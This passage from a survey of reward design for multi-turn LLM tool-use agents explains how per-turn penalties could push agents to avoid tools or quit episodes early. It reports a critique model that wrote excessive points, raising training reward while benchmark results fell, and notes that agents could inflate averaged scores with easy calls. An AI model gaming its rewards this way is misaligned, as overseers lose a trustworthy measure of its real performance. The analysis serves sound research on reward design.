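Two other designs never give a positive reward for a turn. One of them, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), subtracts 0.1 for each turn with an invalid call. It also subtracts 0.1 if the first turn contains no call, so that the agent uses a tool at least once. Without that rule, the easiest way to escape the penalty would be to avoid tools. Even with it, an agent that never calls a tool loses only 0.1, while an agent that makes invalid calls in three turns loses 0.3.

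*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever an observation repeats within an episode. The penalty is meant to teach the agent which actions are possible, on the assumption that every impossible action returns the same error message. An agent can also avoid repeated error messages by giving up, so this rule too could favour ending the episode early, though this is again an inference from the signs of the rewards.

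The evidence is more direct for rewards that encourage extra calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for covering the calls in a reference solution, so making more calls gives it more chances of a match. It also penalizes calls beyond a budget that grows with the length of the reference solution. Removing the penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about 9 points, but this drop alone does not show how many calls the agents made. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques that covered the points in human critiques. It learned to write far too many points, and its benchmark results fell while its training reward rose.

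Other projects avoid adding up rewards over turns. *AdaReasoner* (2026) averages the scores of the tool calls, and *RODS* (2026) uses the fraction of turns that the agent resolved. A constant added to every score then shifts the episode's reward by the same amount, however many turns the episode lasts. However, the step-splitting in *ScalePRM* suggests that agents could learn to raise an average by making easy calls.

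*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the agent uses up its turns but never falls below a fixed minimum. If the factor is 0.5 on the fifth turn and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by then, trying is worth 0.05 and giving up is worth zero. With a penalty of 0.1 per turn instead, trying for five turns would be worth 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so it would be better to give up on the first turn and receive −0.1. Because the multiplier affects only the reward for correct answers, the agent gains nothing by failing sooner.
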